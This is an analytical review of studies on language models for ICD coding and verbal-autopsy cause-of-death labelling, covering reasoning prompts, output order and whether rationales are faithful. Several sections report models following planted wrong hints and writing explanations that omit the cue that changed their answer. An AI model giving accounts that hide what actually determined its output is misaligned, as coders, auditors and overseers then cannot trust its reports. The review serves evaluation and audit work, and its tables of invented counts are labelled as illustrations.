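Asking a model to reason in the prompt is different from using a model trained to reason. In *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs*, Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2025) compared five reasoning models with six others on 1,500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, sampling 150 for each of ten common codes. They asked the models for the primary and secondary diagnoses, "directly as simple as possible", and scored the answers at three levels of the ICD tree. For example, I25 is chronic heart disease caused by narrowed arteries, I25.4 is an aneurysm or tear of a heart artery, and I25.42 is a tear.

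| Average F1, all diagnoses | Category (I25) | Subcategory (I25.4) | Full code (I25.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five reasoning models | 25.6% | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| Mean of six other models | 21.6% | 11.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 39.1% | 27.4% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 31.4% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.2% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 13.8% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
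| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |

The reasoning models score higher on average, but only because of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Reasoner. The other three average 19.2% at the category level, below the mean for the models that don't reason. In the two closest pairs, DeepSeek did better with reasoning, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

Scores for the primary diagnosis alone were much lower. At the category level, the reasoning models averaged 12.3% and the others 8.1%, and for full codes the figures were 3.6% and 2.0%. (Mustafa and colleagues write that the other models were slightly ahead on full codes, but their own averages point the other way.)

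These scores are low partly because of the input. To save money, the researchers ran each summary through software that kept only the medical terms, with a count and a note of whether the text affirmed or denied each one. That removes most of the information about cause and timing that a reasoning model would need to choose a principal diagnosis.

Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, gave models the text of several sections from 300 summaries and asked for the primary diagnosis in words and its code in the older ICD-9. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, named the diagnosis correctly for 90% of patients but gave the right code for only 45.3%. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, got 85% and 40.3%, while Llama 3.1, which isn't one, got 85% and 42.6%. The researchers accepted diagnoses with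 similar wording, so the two measures aren't equally strict. Still, the gap suggests that reasoning helps a model work out the diagnosis more than it helps it recall the code, which a candidate list can supply.

Reasoning can also make a model's answers less stable, which may matter to a hospital that has to justify the same bill twice. In *Can Reasoning LLMs Enhance Clinical Document Classification?* (2025), an earlier study by Mustafa's team, reasoning models averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 68% for non-reasoning models. But the reasoning models were less consistent over repeated runs, at 84% compared with 91%.

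### Telling a model to go step by step

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of step-by-step prompts on clinical text, found that they usually lower accuracy. It tested 95 models in nine languages on 87 tasks, including coding, diagnosis, extracting facts from notes and answering questions. Each model answered once with a prompt that requested only the answer and once with a prompt that told it to work step by step first. The step-by-step prompt lowered the scores of 82 models, and ten of the 13 that improved gained less than a point. Rewriting the prompts four ways for four of the models did not change the direction of the effect.

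The loss grew with the length of the reasoning, even though direct answers to the same questions held up better. It shrank when the reasoning stayed close to the medical concepts in the record. Wrong answers more often followed reasoning full of numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count. On three hospital-record tasks, a second model judging the reasoning found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's texts and in about a quarter of those from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. A clinician who reviewed a sample noticed that models had treated past conditions as current, the same error that leads to an old stroke being coded as I63.

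These results appear to contradict the benchmarks in which reasoning models did better. A comparison in the study's appendix largely resolves the conflict. Wu and colleagues ran six Qwen3 models with private reasoning on and off, and averaged the scores over all 87 tasks.

| Qwen3 model, parameters | Private reasoning off, direct answer | Off, told to go step by step | On, direct answer | On, told to go step by step |
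|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| 32 billion | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 30 billion | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 14 billion | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 8 billion | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 4 billion | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 37.0 |

Turning on the private reasoning that the model had learned in training raised every score on clinical text, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Telling the model to go step by step lowered eleven of the twelve scores, whether or not private reasoning was on. Part of that loss may come from the answer format, since software is more likely to extract the wrong part of a long visible answer.

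### Size, task or date

Wu and colleagues found that weaker models lost more from step-by-step prompts, which agrees with Haiku's large loss and Sonnet's gain in the five-prompt study. But smaller models did not always lose more. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 6.5 points with private reasoning off, while the 4-billion one lost almost nothing. The very small models that Wang and colleagues tested on MIMIC-IV gained a little from step-by-step prompts, but their scores were so low (0.6% to 3.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model) that the gain had no practical value.

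The task explains more of the difference. Llama 3.3 lost 3 points from step-by-step prompting in the study by Wu and colleagues. In *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models*, the same model's accuracy rose from 72% to 81% when it reasoned step by step several times and took the most common answer. The task was to apply RECIST, a set of rules that sorts cancer patients by how much their tumours have grown or shrunk, to 142 structured reports. Because the researchers introduced the reasoning and the voting together, some of the gain may come from the voting. But written steps could plausibly help with a task that requires comparing measurements with thresholds.

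Two 2026 studies of ordinary text classification found similar results. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared seven reasoning methods across ten models on classifying news topics, question types, sentiment and sarcasm. Simple step-by-step reasoning typically improved large models' scores by 1 to 3%. More elaborate methods often did no better than a direct answer, and some methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning lowered scores in 36 to 57% of the comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks, but in only 14% on a harder task, emotion recognition.

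By that logic, reasoning should help little with coding a note that contains "type 2 diabetes" and more with coding a death in which the durations of the conditions determine the underlying cause. None of these studies tested that directly.

A study's date matters because developers now train most leading models to reason, and the older prompting studies mainly covered models without that training. There is little evidence on diagnosis coding with current models. Yock and colleagues removed lookup tools and some instructions from Claude Opus 4.6 but did not turn off its reasoning. They found that models tended to come across correct codes earlier in a session than incorrect ones, which gives some reason to doubt that a longer search is better.

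### Label first against rationale first

The usual advice to put reasoning first comes from problems where the steps produce the answer. In a well-known example from *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024), Claude was asked whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and got it wrong when it had to answer first but right when it had to reason first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) offers the explanation that models generate text token by token, so an answer-first format makes them commit to an answer before they have reasoned.

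Tests on reading tasks gave different results. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 classify documents and quote the supporting passages, either before or after the label. GPT-4 was more accurate with the label first on four of five datasets, by 4 to 5 points. On one of these, a set of health claims, its accuracy was 83.5% with the label first and 78.3% with the quotations first. Gemini showed no significant difference. The comparison is flawed because the accuracy figures leave out answers with no valid quotation. With quotations first, this excluded 15% of GPT-4's answers on the health claims and 40% on another dataset. On the three datasets where few answers were excluded, GPT-4 was still about 4 points more accurate with the label first.

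In the October 2025 coding study, Haiku had an F1 of 40.6 when it gave each code before its description and 30.4 when it gave the description first. After fine-tuning, the scores were 56.9 and 52.0. A description is not a rationale, and the researchers don't explain the result, but it suggests that naming the disease first doesn't make the code easier to find.

The clearest test of order comes from training. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models to predict from a person's health history whether they would develop dementia within five years. A language model that was given the correct outcome wrote the training rationales. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that the model gives a person who developed dementia a higher score than one who did not.

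| What the model learned to write | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then the same rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

A clinical expert rated the rationales highly, and similar ones helped when the researchers put them in the prompt as worked examples. Su and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between training and use. During training, the label followed a rationale written by a model that had been given the correct label. In use, it followed a rationale that the fine-tuned model had written without the correct label, and that rationale could be misleading. Putting the label first removes the mismatch. The study was about prediction, which is harder than coding an existing diagnosis, but the same risk applies to training a coding model on explanations generated for already coded records.

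### Which order to use

The best order depends on what the fields are for.

| Purpose | Order of output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with a model that reasons privately | Label, rationale | The reasoning has already happened, and a visible version before the label tends to lower accuracy |
| Choosing an underlying cause or principal diagnosis with a model that does not reason privately | Conditions with dates and quotations, label, rationale | The model has to write down the order of events before it can use it |
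| Coding plainly stated diagnoses in bulk | Label, with a rationale only if someone will read it | Extra reasoning gains little and costs tokens |
| Getting a confidence figure from token probabilities | Label alone, in a separate call | After written reasoning, the probability mostly measures how clearly the text states its conclusion |
| Creating training examples from coded records | Label, rationale | Whoever wrote the rationale already knew the label |

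The second row is an inference from the tumour-response result and how generation works, not a finding from a test on death records. If software enforces the label set by masking tokens, the mask should apply only to the label.

A rationale written after the label can still help find errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), models labelled classroom conversations and justified each label, and software used the wording of the justifications to help predict which labels were wrong. A coding department could try this to decide which records to check.

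LA-VA's output order suits GPT-5 because GPT-5 can reason privately before it answers. A cheaper model without private reasoning couldn't work out the timeline first under the instruction to "hide the chain-of-thought". A health ministry using the same template with such a model would have to add the timeline as a visible field before the label.

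## Does the rationale report what produced the code?

A rationale's plausibility is how convincing it is to an expert reader, and its faithfulness is how far it reflects what determined the model's answer. A rationale can be plausible and still leave out what determined the code. A reader can judge plausibility by comparing the rationale with the record, but judging faithfulness requires changing the record and running the model again.

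Take again the woman with diabetes, renal failure and pneumonia. Suppose her daughter also told the interviewer that the hospital had blamed "her sugar". The model returns Diabetes, with this rationale: "Fifteen years of diabetes led to two years of renal failure, and the three-day pneumonia was a final complication." Every fact in it is in the interview, and the label is correct under WHO's rules. A tester then edits the interview, with these invented results:

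| Edit | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Diabetes |
| Swap the durations of diabetes and renal failure | Diabetes |
| Delete the daughter's remark | Pneumonia |

The swap should have changed the label to Renal Failure, so the durations in the rationale probably had little effect on the answer. The answer was determined by the daughter's remark, which the rationale doesn't mention.

A model can reasonably rely on a relative's report of a hospital's diagnosis, because that diagnosis is good evidence. But LA-VA's adult test data come from deaths in health facilities, and relatives of people who die at home often have no diagnosis to report. A model that depended on such reports would do worse on home deaths, and a health ministry could not learn this from rationales full of timings and symptoms.

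### How the tests work

The most direct test removes the evidence that the rationale cites. The tester runs the model, notes the label and the cited evidence, deletes that evidence from the record and runs the model again. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for rationales, turned this into two measures. If *x* is the record, *e* the cited evidence and *y* the label the model gave for the full record,

Comprehensiveness = P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x* without *e*)

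Sufficiency = P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *e* alone)

A faithful rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the label becomes much less likely without the evidence. Its sufficiency is close to zero, because the evidence alone makes the label about as likely as the whole record does. Suppose the model gives Diabetes a probability of 0.80 from the woman's full interview, 0.75 without the three illnesses and their durations, and 0.45 from those facts alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.05 and sufficiency is 0.35, both poor scores.

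Deleting cited symptoms can also make a faithful rationale look unfaithful. If a relative mentions a cough, a fever and fast breathing, a model may answer Pneumonia and cite all three. Any two may be enough for that answer, so a tester who deletes one symptom at a time may conclude that none mattered. Deleting all three together avoids this mistake.

For some cited facts, the tester has to change the fact so that it no longer supports the label, rather than delete it. For example, deleting the durations leaves the woman's correct label unchanged, but swapping them means they no longer support it.

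Another test adds a biasing cue to the prompt, such as a note that the answer is B. The tester keeps the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer and counts how many explanations mention the cue. An explanation that omits the cue leaves out something that changed the answer, but mentioning it doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is accurate.

When a model writes its reasoning before the answer, a tester can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then have the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the altered steps. Users of GPT-5 can't run this test because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning. The test can't work on LA-VA's rationale either, because the model writes it after the label.

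In the last common test, researchers reword the record without changing its medical content. If the label changes, the wording influenced it, which a clinical rationale is unlikely to mention. An unchanged label is weaker evidence for the rationale than a changed label is against it, because a model can give the same label each time without using the reasons it cites.

### From 2023 to reasoning models

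Two studies from 2023 established these methods for chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model generates before its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranged worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models then chose the option in that position more often, but their explanations gave other reasons. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short, added mistakes and reworded it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

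*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mentioned cues in the cue test significantly more often than other models did, across several kinds of cue. The researchers suspect that training with rule-based rewards encourages this.

It is hard to say how much better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that influenced it 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model. It suggests that its hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the model judging the explanations used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Faithfulness rates therefore depend heavily on the test, and it is safest to compare models only within one study. Even at 74.8%, about one in four of the influenced answers did not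 mention the hint.

These cue tests used artificial hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) extends the concern to more ordinary prompts. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the visible answer can also differ from the private reasoning. This difference matters for LA-VA because its users see only the label and a one-sentence rationale. GPT-5's hidden reasoning could cover the daughter's remark at length while the rationale omits it.

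### Tests on medical questions

Few studies have tested faithfulness in medicine. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call faithfulness the weakest part of current evaluation. They found one clinical study that tested whether the stated reasoning caused the answer, and that study used multiple-choice questions. Most of the scoring schemes they reviewed judge the quality of the written reasoning instead.

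In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (March 2026) tested three commercial models, since replaced by newer ones, on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and had to support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a marker for deleted text and asked the question again. Separately, they added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

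| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the unedited questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Steps whose removal changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that broke a right answer | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that fixed a wrong answer | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

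So only about one step in ten affected the answer. That probably understates how much of the evidence the models used, because the same fact often appears twice. In the study's own example, the researchers delete "recurrent bacterial infections" from a baby boy's case, but the next sentence still says bacterial infections have put him in hospital. On the other hand, Afolabi and colleagues describe no reruns of unedited questions, so some of the changes in answers may be due to chance.

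They also conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but their own figures contradict this. Removal fixed 31% of GPT-5's wrong answers and broke 5% of its right ones, but GPT-5 had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so removal fixed about 2.5 answers and broke about 4.6. The same calculation for Claude gives a loss of about 7.5 points, which supports the 8-point drop in the paper's table over the 1-point drop in its text.

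The hints provide the strongest evidence of unfaithfulness. GPT-5 followed the wrong hint in 74 of 100 questions and never mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, but followed it 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. The researchers found mentions by searching for set phrases, such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones. The hints also stated outright which answer was supposedly correct, which is cruder than anything likely to appear in a medical record. The positional bias from 2023 had nearly disappeared. When the right answer in the worked examples was always B and B was wrong in the test question, the models chose B 1 to 2% of the time.

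Models can do poorly on these tests and still give answers that sound highly plausible. Five physicians rated all three models' answers to 30 medical forum questions between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5 for logical consistency.

### Accuracy and consistency as warning signs

A coding department could skip these tests if faithful models were also the most accurate or consistent ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026) examined this with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model gave its answer and listed key clinical concepts. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and counted it as causal if the answer changed. They also ran each question ten times and had GPT-4o-mini reword it three ways.

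| Model | Accuracy | Same answer across ten runs | Removed concepts that changed the answer | Same answer after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 87% | 96% | 23% | 90% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 92% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 25% | 84% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 28% | 70% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 73% | 28% | 49% |

Overall, 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal. The share was lower when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), and it fell as answers became more consistent (correlation −0.47). Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%. So when two models agree on a code, that is poor evidence that they relied on the same findings.

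Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach right answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. Question difficulty is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. An easy question usually has several clues pointing to the same answer, so deleting one doesn't change the model's answer, and the model is also likely to be right and consistent. On a hard question the model is unsure, and almost any edit can change its answer.

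Chance may explain more of the result. Across the six models, about 12% of repeated runs gave a different answer with no edit. If answers varied as much in the runs with a concept removed, up to about half of the "causal" concepts could be ordinary variation. This makes the study weaker evidence that accurate models are less faithful, though it remains true that a correct or repeated answer doesn't show that the stated reasons mattered.

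Its worked example also shows that the edits are hard to get right. The case describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Two of the concepts counted as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions that the printed case doesn't mention, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. One rewording changed the answer, but it also lost medical information by replacing the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features".

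Matching patients to clinical trials is closer to coding, because the model reads a patient's record and applies fixed criteria. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), researchers edited the records of rejected patients so that the model's stated reasons no longer held. GPT-5 changed its decision in 59.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0%. A second model had screened out contradictory edits, but a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample valid. Even if none of the invalid edits changed GPT-5's decision, only about 74% of the valid ones would have changed it (59.5 / 80), so its stated reasons were at best incomplete in the remaining quarter.

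### Rationales for ICD codes

The closest evidence on diagnosis coding comes from *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025). Each rationale is a set of passages from a discharge summary, from single words to whole sentences, that support a given code. An annotator with a medical degree marked 5,391 such passages in 150 MIMIC-IV summaries, an average of 36 per summary.

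The researchers measured the plausibility of rationales from other sources by how closely they matched the annotator's. The table gives F1 scores on 64 summaries. The stricter measure requires the same passage in the same place, while the looser one counts shared words wherever they occur.

| Source of the rationale | Same passage | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.6% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.6% | 35.0% |
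| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.5% | 26.0% |
| Disease names that people had linked to codes | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| PLM-ICD | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| LAAT | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| CAML | 0.1% | 6.5% |

The last three are trained classifiers, including PLM-ICD from the earlier comparisons. Their rationales are the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the decision about a code. The language models' scores look low, but people also disagree about rationales. A second annotator who marked some of the codes in 13 summaries matched the first at 31.6% for passages and 53.3% for words.

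To test faithfulness, Li and colleagues reran the classifiers on only the 200 tokens, and then on everything except those tokens. The table gives the share of each classifier's eight top-ranked codes that were correct on MIMIC-IV with the full set of codes.

| Classifier | Whole summary | Only the 200 tokens | Without the 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 69.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% |
| LAAT | 69.0% | 60.5% | 18.7% |
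| CAML | 66.1% | 48.4% | 54.8% |

PLM-ICD kept most of its precision when it saw only its rationales, about 13% of the text, and lost almost half when it saw only the rest. Its rationales are therefore reasonably faithful, although they match the annotator's so poorly that the researchers call them randomly distributed. CAML did better without its 200 rationale tokens than with them alone, so attention is a much poorer guide to that classifier's predictions.

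The language models' rationales are the most plausible, but the study has no faithfulness results for them. The researchers gave Gemini a summary, one code and the code's description, and asked for the supporting passages. Gemini did not choose the code, so its rationales can show why a person might accept it but do not explain a decision Gemini made. The same would be true at a hospital that used one model to assign codes and another to find the evidence.

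A more plausible rationale isn't necessarily more faithful. Adding the annotator's examples to Gemini's prompt raised its exact-word-match score for high blood pressure (code I10) from 27.0% to 53.8%. The examples showed Gemini which passages a person would mark, but nothing in the process involved how anyone had chosen the code.

One of the study's other models ties the rationale to the code by design. It learns to mark passages in a summary and attach a code to each, and it assigns the summary only those codes. The marked passage is therefore a real step towards the code, though other words nearby may have influenced which passage the model marked. On the 50 most common codes, the model nearly matched PLM-ICD trained on the same data in micro F1 (67.8% compared with 68.2%) but did worse in macro F1 (53.5% compared with 61.1%).

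### What the required template does to the rationale

LA-VA's prompt requires the model to cover timing, mechanism and other illnesses or injuries in every rationale, whether or not each one affected the label. For a man who drowned, there may be no other illness or injury to report. In Dar es Salaam, where narratives averaged 12 words, a model may have to infer the timing from the questionnaire or make it up.

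LA-VA's worked examples illustrate the problem. The instruction requires the third part of each rationale to address other illnesses, but the rationales for the child and the newborn omit it. Only the adult rationale includes this part, and it mentions diabetes, which does not appear in the case. A model could learn from these examples that the third part is optional.

No study has measured how LA-VA's template affects faithfulness, but the length of the required list clearly affects the scores in other work. In the worked example by Bolla and colleagues, the model lists five concepts. If only two facts decide a case, a list of five can't score above 40%, even if it includes both. Some of the unused concepts in their study are probably padding to fill the required list.

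A fixed template makes rationales easy to compare across thousands of deaths, but it also hides whether timing determined the code in a given death or was mentioned because the prompt required it.

Different prompt wording might help. In the trial-matching study, one system, LLMMatch, changed its decision in 48.9% of cases when its stated reasons no longer held. The figure rose to 57.7% when the prompt told it to list the changes that would make the patient eligible. A similar prompt for LA-VA would ask for the one fact most likely to change the label if it were different, and would allow "none" for other illnesses. The gain of about 9 points suggests that this would improve the rationales but not make them reliable.

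### Checking an unfaithful rationale against the record

One could reasonably reply that a coding department needs evidence for the code and doesn't need to know how the model reached it. An auditor who finds "type 2 diabetes" in the doctor's notes can approve E11.9 even if the model relied on something else. Human coders may also find the best justification after choosing a code.

This is a good argument for diagnoses that the record states plainly, and software can do part of the checking. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes an audit that compares every cited measurement, visit and value with the patient's record. It takes little enough computation to run on every prediction. A second audit, which takes more computation, masks the cited items for a random sample of patients and counts an item as influential if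 the predicted probability moves by at least 0.10.

Rationales are easiest to check when they quote the source text. When Li and colleagues told Gemini to copy passages exactly, about 93% of some 6.2 million passages matched the original almost word for word. LA-VA's one-sentence summaries have no quotations, so a person checking them has to find each fact in the interview.

Checks of this kind can also expose codes that have no supporting evidence. In dozens of the 150 summaries, the annotators found no evidence for at least one code the hospital had assigned, most often Z87.891 (a history of nicotine dependence), so a model asked to justify such a code would have no text to quote.

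Even an accurate quotation may not justify the code, as when a model cites insulin as evidence of diabetes. The rationale may also omit contrary evidence. A model that wrongly returned K70.31, alcoholic cirrhosis with ascites, could quote "alcoholic cirrhosis" accurately and leave out "without ascites". To catch this, the reviewer has to search the rest of the record, and the rationale may affect how well they do that.

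The reply is weakest for verbal autopsy, because an interview seldom states the cause of death and the same facts may support Pneumonia, AIDS and Tuberculosis. A reader who finds the cited cough and weight loss in the interview can confirm those facts but not the choice of label. Nor can a reader use this check to predict how the model will behave in other cases, as with the daughter's remark, or a developer use it to find which line of the prompt to fix.

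Clinicians can identify evidence that looks suspicious, but only rerunning the model without it shows its effect. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) deleted skin findings from several cases and rescored the same candidate diagnoses. In a hernia case and an influenza case, the target diagnosis then scored higher relative to the other candidates, so the skin findings had been lowering its relative score. The score fell in a case of lupus, a disease that often affects the skin.

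### A test for LA-VA's rationales

Chen and McCormick have published their code, and researchers can obtain the PHMRC interviews, so an outside team could test the rationales. The test would need a current model or continued access to GPT-5, and a sample of perhaps 200 adult deaths.

1. **Collect the answers.** Run the printed prompt on each interview and store the label and rationale. Run the unedited interview a second time to measure how often the label changes by chance.
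2. **Check the facts.** Have a person look for each cited fact in the questionnaire and narrative, and count invented ones separately. A fact that is not in the interview can't be edited.
3. **Change one cited fact at a time.** For each of the three parts of the rationale, a clinician edits the interview so that the fact no longer supports the label. If the rationale cites sudden chest pain, the edited interview describes weeks of breathlessness, in both the questionnaire and the narrative.
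4. **Change an uncited fact of the same kind.** This is the control, because a label that changes after any edit shows little about the rationale.
5. **Reject bad edits.** A second clinician, who doesn't know the model's answers, removes interviews that have become contradictory.

Other illnesses need a different test, because the rationale often mentions them only to dismiss them, as in "diabetes noted but not terminal". Deleting the diabetes then shouldn't change the label, whether the model weighed it or ignored it. The clinician should instead make the illness severe enough to be the likely cause of death, for example by adding a diabetic coma. If the label still doesn't change, the model probably wasn't weighing the illness.

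The table shows how the results might look. All the counts are invented, and each is the number of labels out of 200 that changed.

| Part of the rationale | Cited fact edited | Uncited fact edited | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 60 (30%) | 44 (22%) | 20 (10%) |
| Immediate mechanism | 130 (65%) | 50 (25%) | 20 (10%) |
| Other illnesses or injuries | 26 (13%) | 24 (12%) | 20 (10%) |

With these counts, the mechanism in the rationale would be informative, because editing it changed the label 40 percentage points more often than editing an uncited fact did. Timing would be doubtful, because a gap of 8 points in 200 deaths could easily be chance. A reader would learn almost nothing about what produced the label from the statements about other illnesses. LA-VA's developers could then keep the mechanism, drop the statements about other illnesses, and repeat the timing test on more deaths.

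The same team should also test for influences that the template has no place for. They could take 200 interviews not originally labelled Malaria and add a sentence saying that neighbours thought the person had died of malaria. Suppose, again with invented counts, that 62 labels switch to Malaria, compared with 4 in reruns of the unchanged interviews, and that 7 of the 62 rationales mention the neighbours. Then 55 of the 62 rationales, or 89%, would omit an opinion that had probably changed the label. The team could repeat the test on the same interviews with a prompt that asks for any such opinion to be included in the rationale, to see whether that share falls.

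## Does a short rationale help the person who checks the code?

A short rationale can save a checker time by pointing to the right place in the record, even if it doesn't reflect how the model chose the code. How much this mismatch matters depends on the checker's task.

| Task | What the checker needs | Must the rationale be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the code | The passage where a clinician states the diagnosis | No |
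| Correct the code | The detail that rules it out, such as "without ascites" | Only to fix a prompt that keeps causing the error |
| Query the clinician | Findings that suggest a diagnosis nobody wrote down | No |
| Defend a claim | Passages that justify the code under the official rules | Only if the dispute is about how the software behaves |

A query should present the findings without steering the clinician towards an answer, so a rationale that argues for a code is a poor basis for a query. To defend a single claim, a hospital has to show that the record supports the code. But if the insurer alleges that the software habitually adds higher-paying codes, the hospital has to explain why the model chooses them, and an unfaithful rationale can't show that.

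### Trials with working coders

In four small trials, people coded records with and without suggestions from software. The trial in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (2021) involved eight coders in Taiwan. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Norway and Sweden each coded 20 hospital notes, ten with a list of five to seven suggested codes. In *MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four Chinese coders coded the same 100 records three times, with three-week breaks. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed ten coders at a Taiwanese hospital for 13 weeks of routine work on 10,688 discharge summaries.

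| Trial | Time with suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2021 | No significant change | Median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Norway and Sweden, long notes | Median fell from 270 to 122 seconds | 62% to 67%, not significant |
| Norway and Sweden, short notes | Median rose from 102 to 119 seconds, not significant | 60% to 70%, not significant |
| China, coders with under two years' experience | Speed up 34% | Up 8.7% |
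| China, coders with two to five years' experience | Speed up 37% | Up 3.4% |
| Taiwan, 2026 | Faster with all three models | Maintained, according to the researchers |

Suggestions seem to save time mainly when there is a lot to read. They may also help weaker coders more than strong ones. In the 2021 trial, the score of the weakest unaided coder rose from 0.65 to 0.89, while that of the strongest fell from 0.98 to 0.95, though chance alone would produce some of that pattern.

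The time savings in the 2026 trial are harder to interpret. One of the three models, an older type of neural network called HAN, had an F1 of only 0.22 on the trial's records, compared with at least 0.75 for the language model BioMistral. Coders were still significantly faster with HAN than without any model. Suggestions that are mostly wrong shouldn't save much work, so something else probably contributed. Coders used AI for 37% of summaries in October and 91% in December, so the unaided work was concentrated early in the trial. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that changes over time may have affected the results.

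Two of the trials involved explanations, but neither isolates their effect. HAN highlighted the key terms behind each code, and coders rated it less favourably than BioMistral, perhaps only because HAN's codes were poor. In the Chinese trial, MKE-Coder showed supporting passages from the record next to each code, much as MedCodER does, while another system, MSMN, showed only the codes. Less experienced coders were 6.7% more accurate with MKE-Coder than with MSMN. But MKE-Coder itself was also more accurate than MSMN on the full test set (74.3% compared with 68.5%), which could explain the whole difference.

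### Wrong suggestions that reviewers accept

None of the four trials reports how often coders accepted a wrong suggestion, with or without an explanation. Chomutare and colleagues logged whether participants accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, but published no rates. The acceptance rate for wrong suggestions is the most important missing figure, because a persuasive rationale could raise average accuracy and still make coders worse at catching errors.

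In an invented example, checkers accept 85% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones without a rationale, and 95% and 60% with a persuasive one. In this example, a checker who rejects a wrong suggestion always finds the right code, and one who rejects a right suggestion always ends up with a wrong code.

| Per 100 codes | No rationale | Persuasive rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Model right 80 times: wrong suggestions accepted | 8 | 12 |
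| Model right 80 times: final codes correct | 80 | 84 |
| Model right 60 times: wrong suggestions accepted | 16 | 24 |
| Model right 60 times: final codes correct | 75 | 73 |

A trial at the first hospital would show that rationales help, but the same rationales do harm at the second, where the model is less accurate. Such a drop in accuracy is realistic, since BioMistral's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when Dai and colleagues ran it, without retraining, on records from another Taiwanese hospital.

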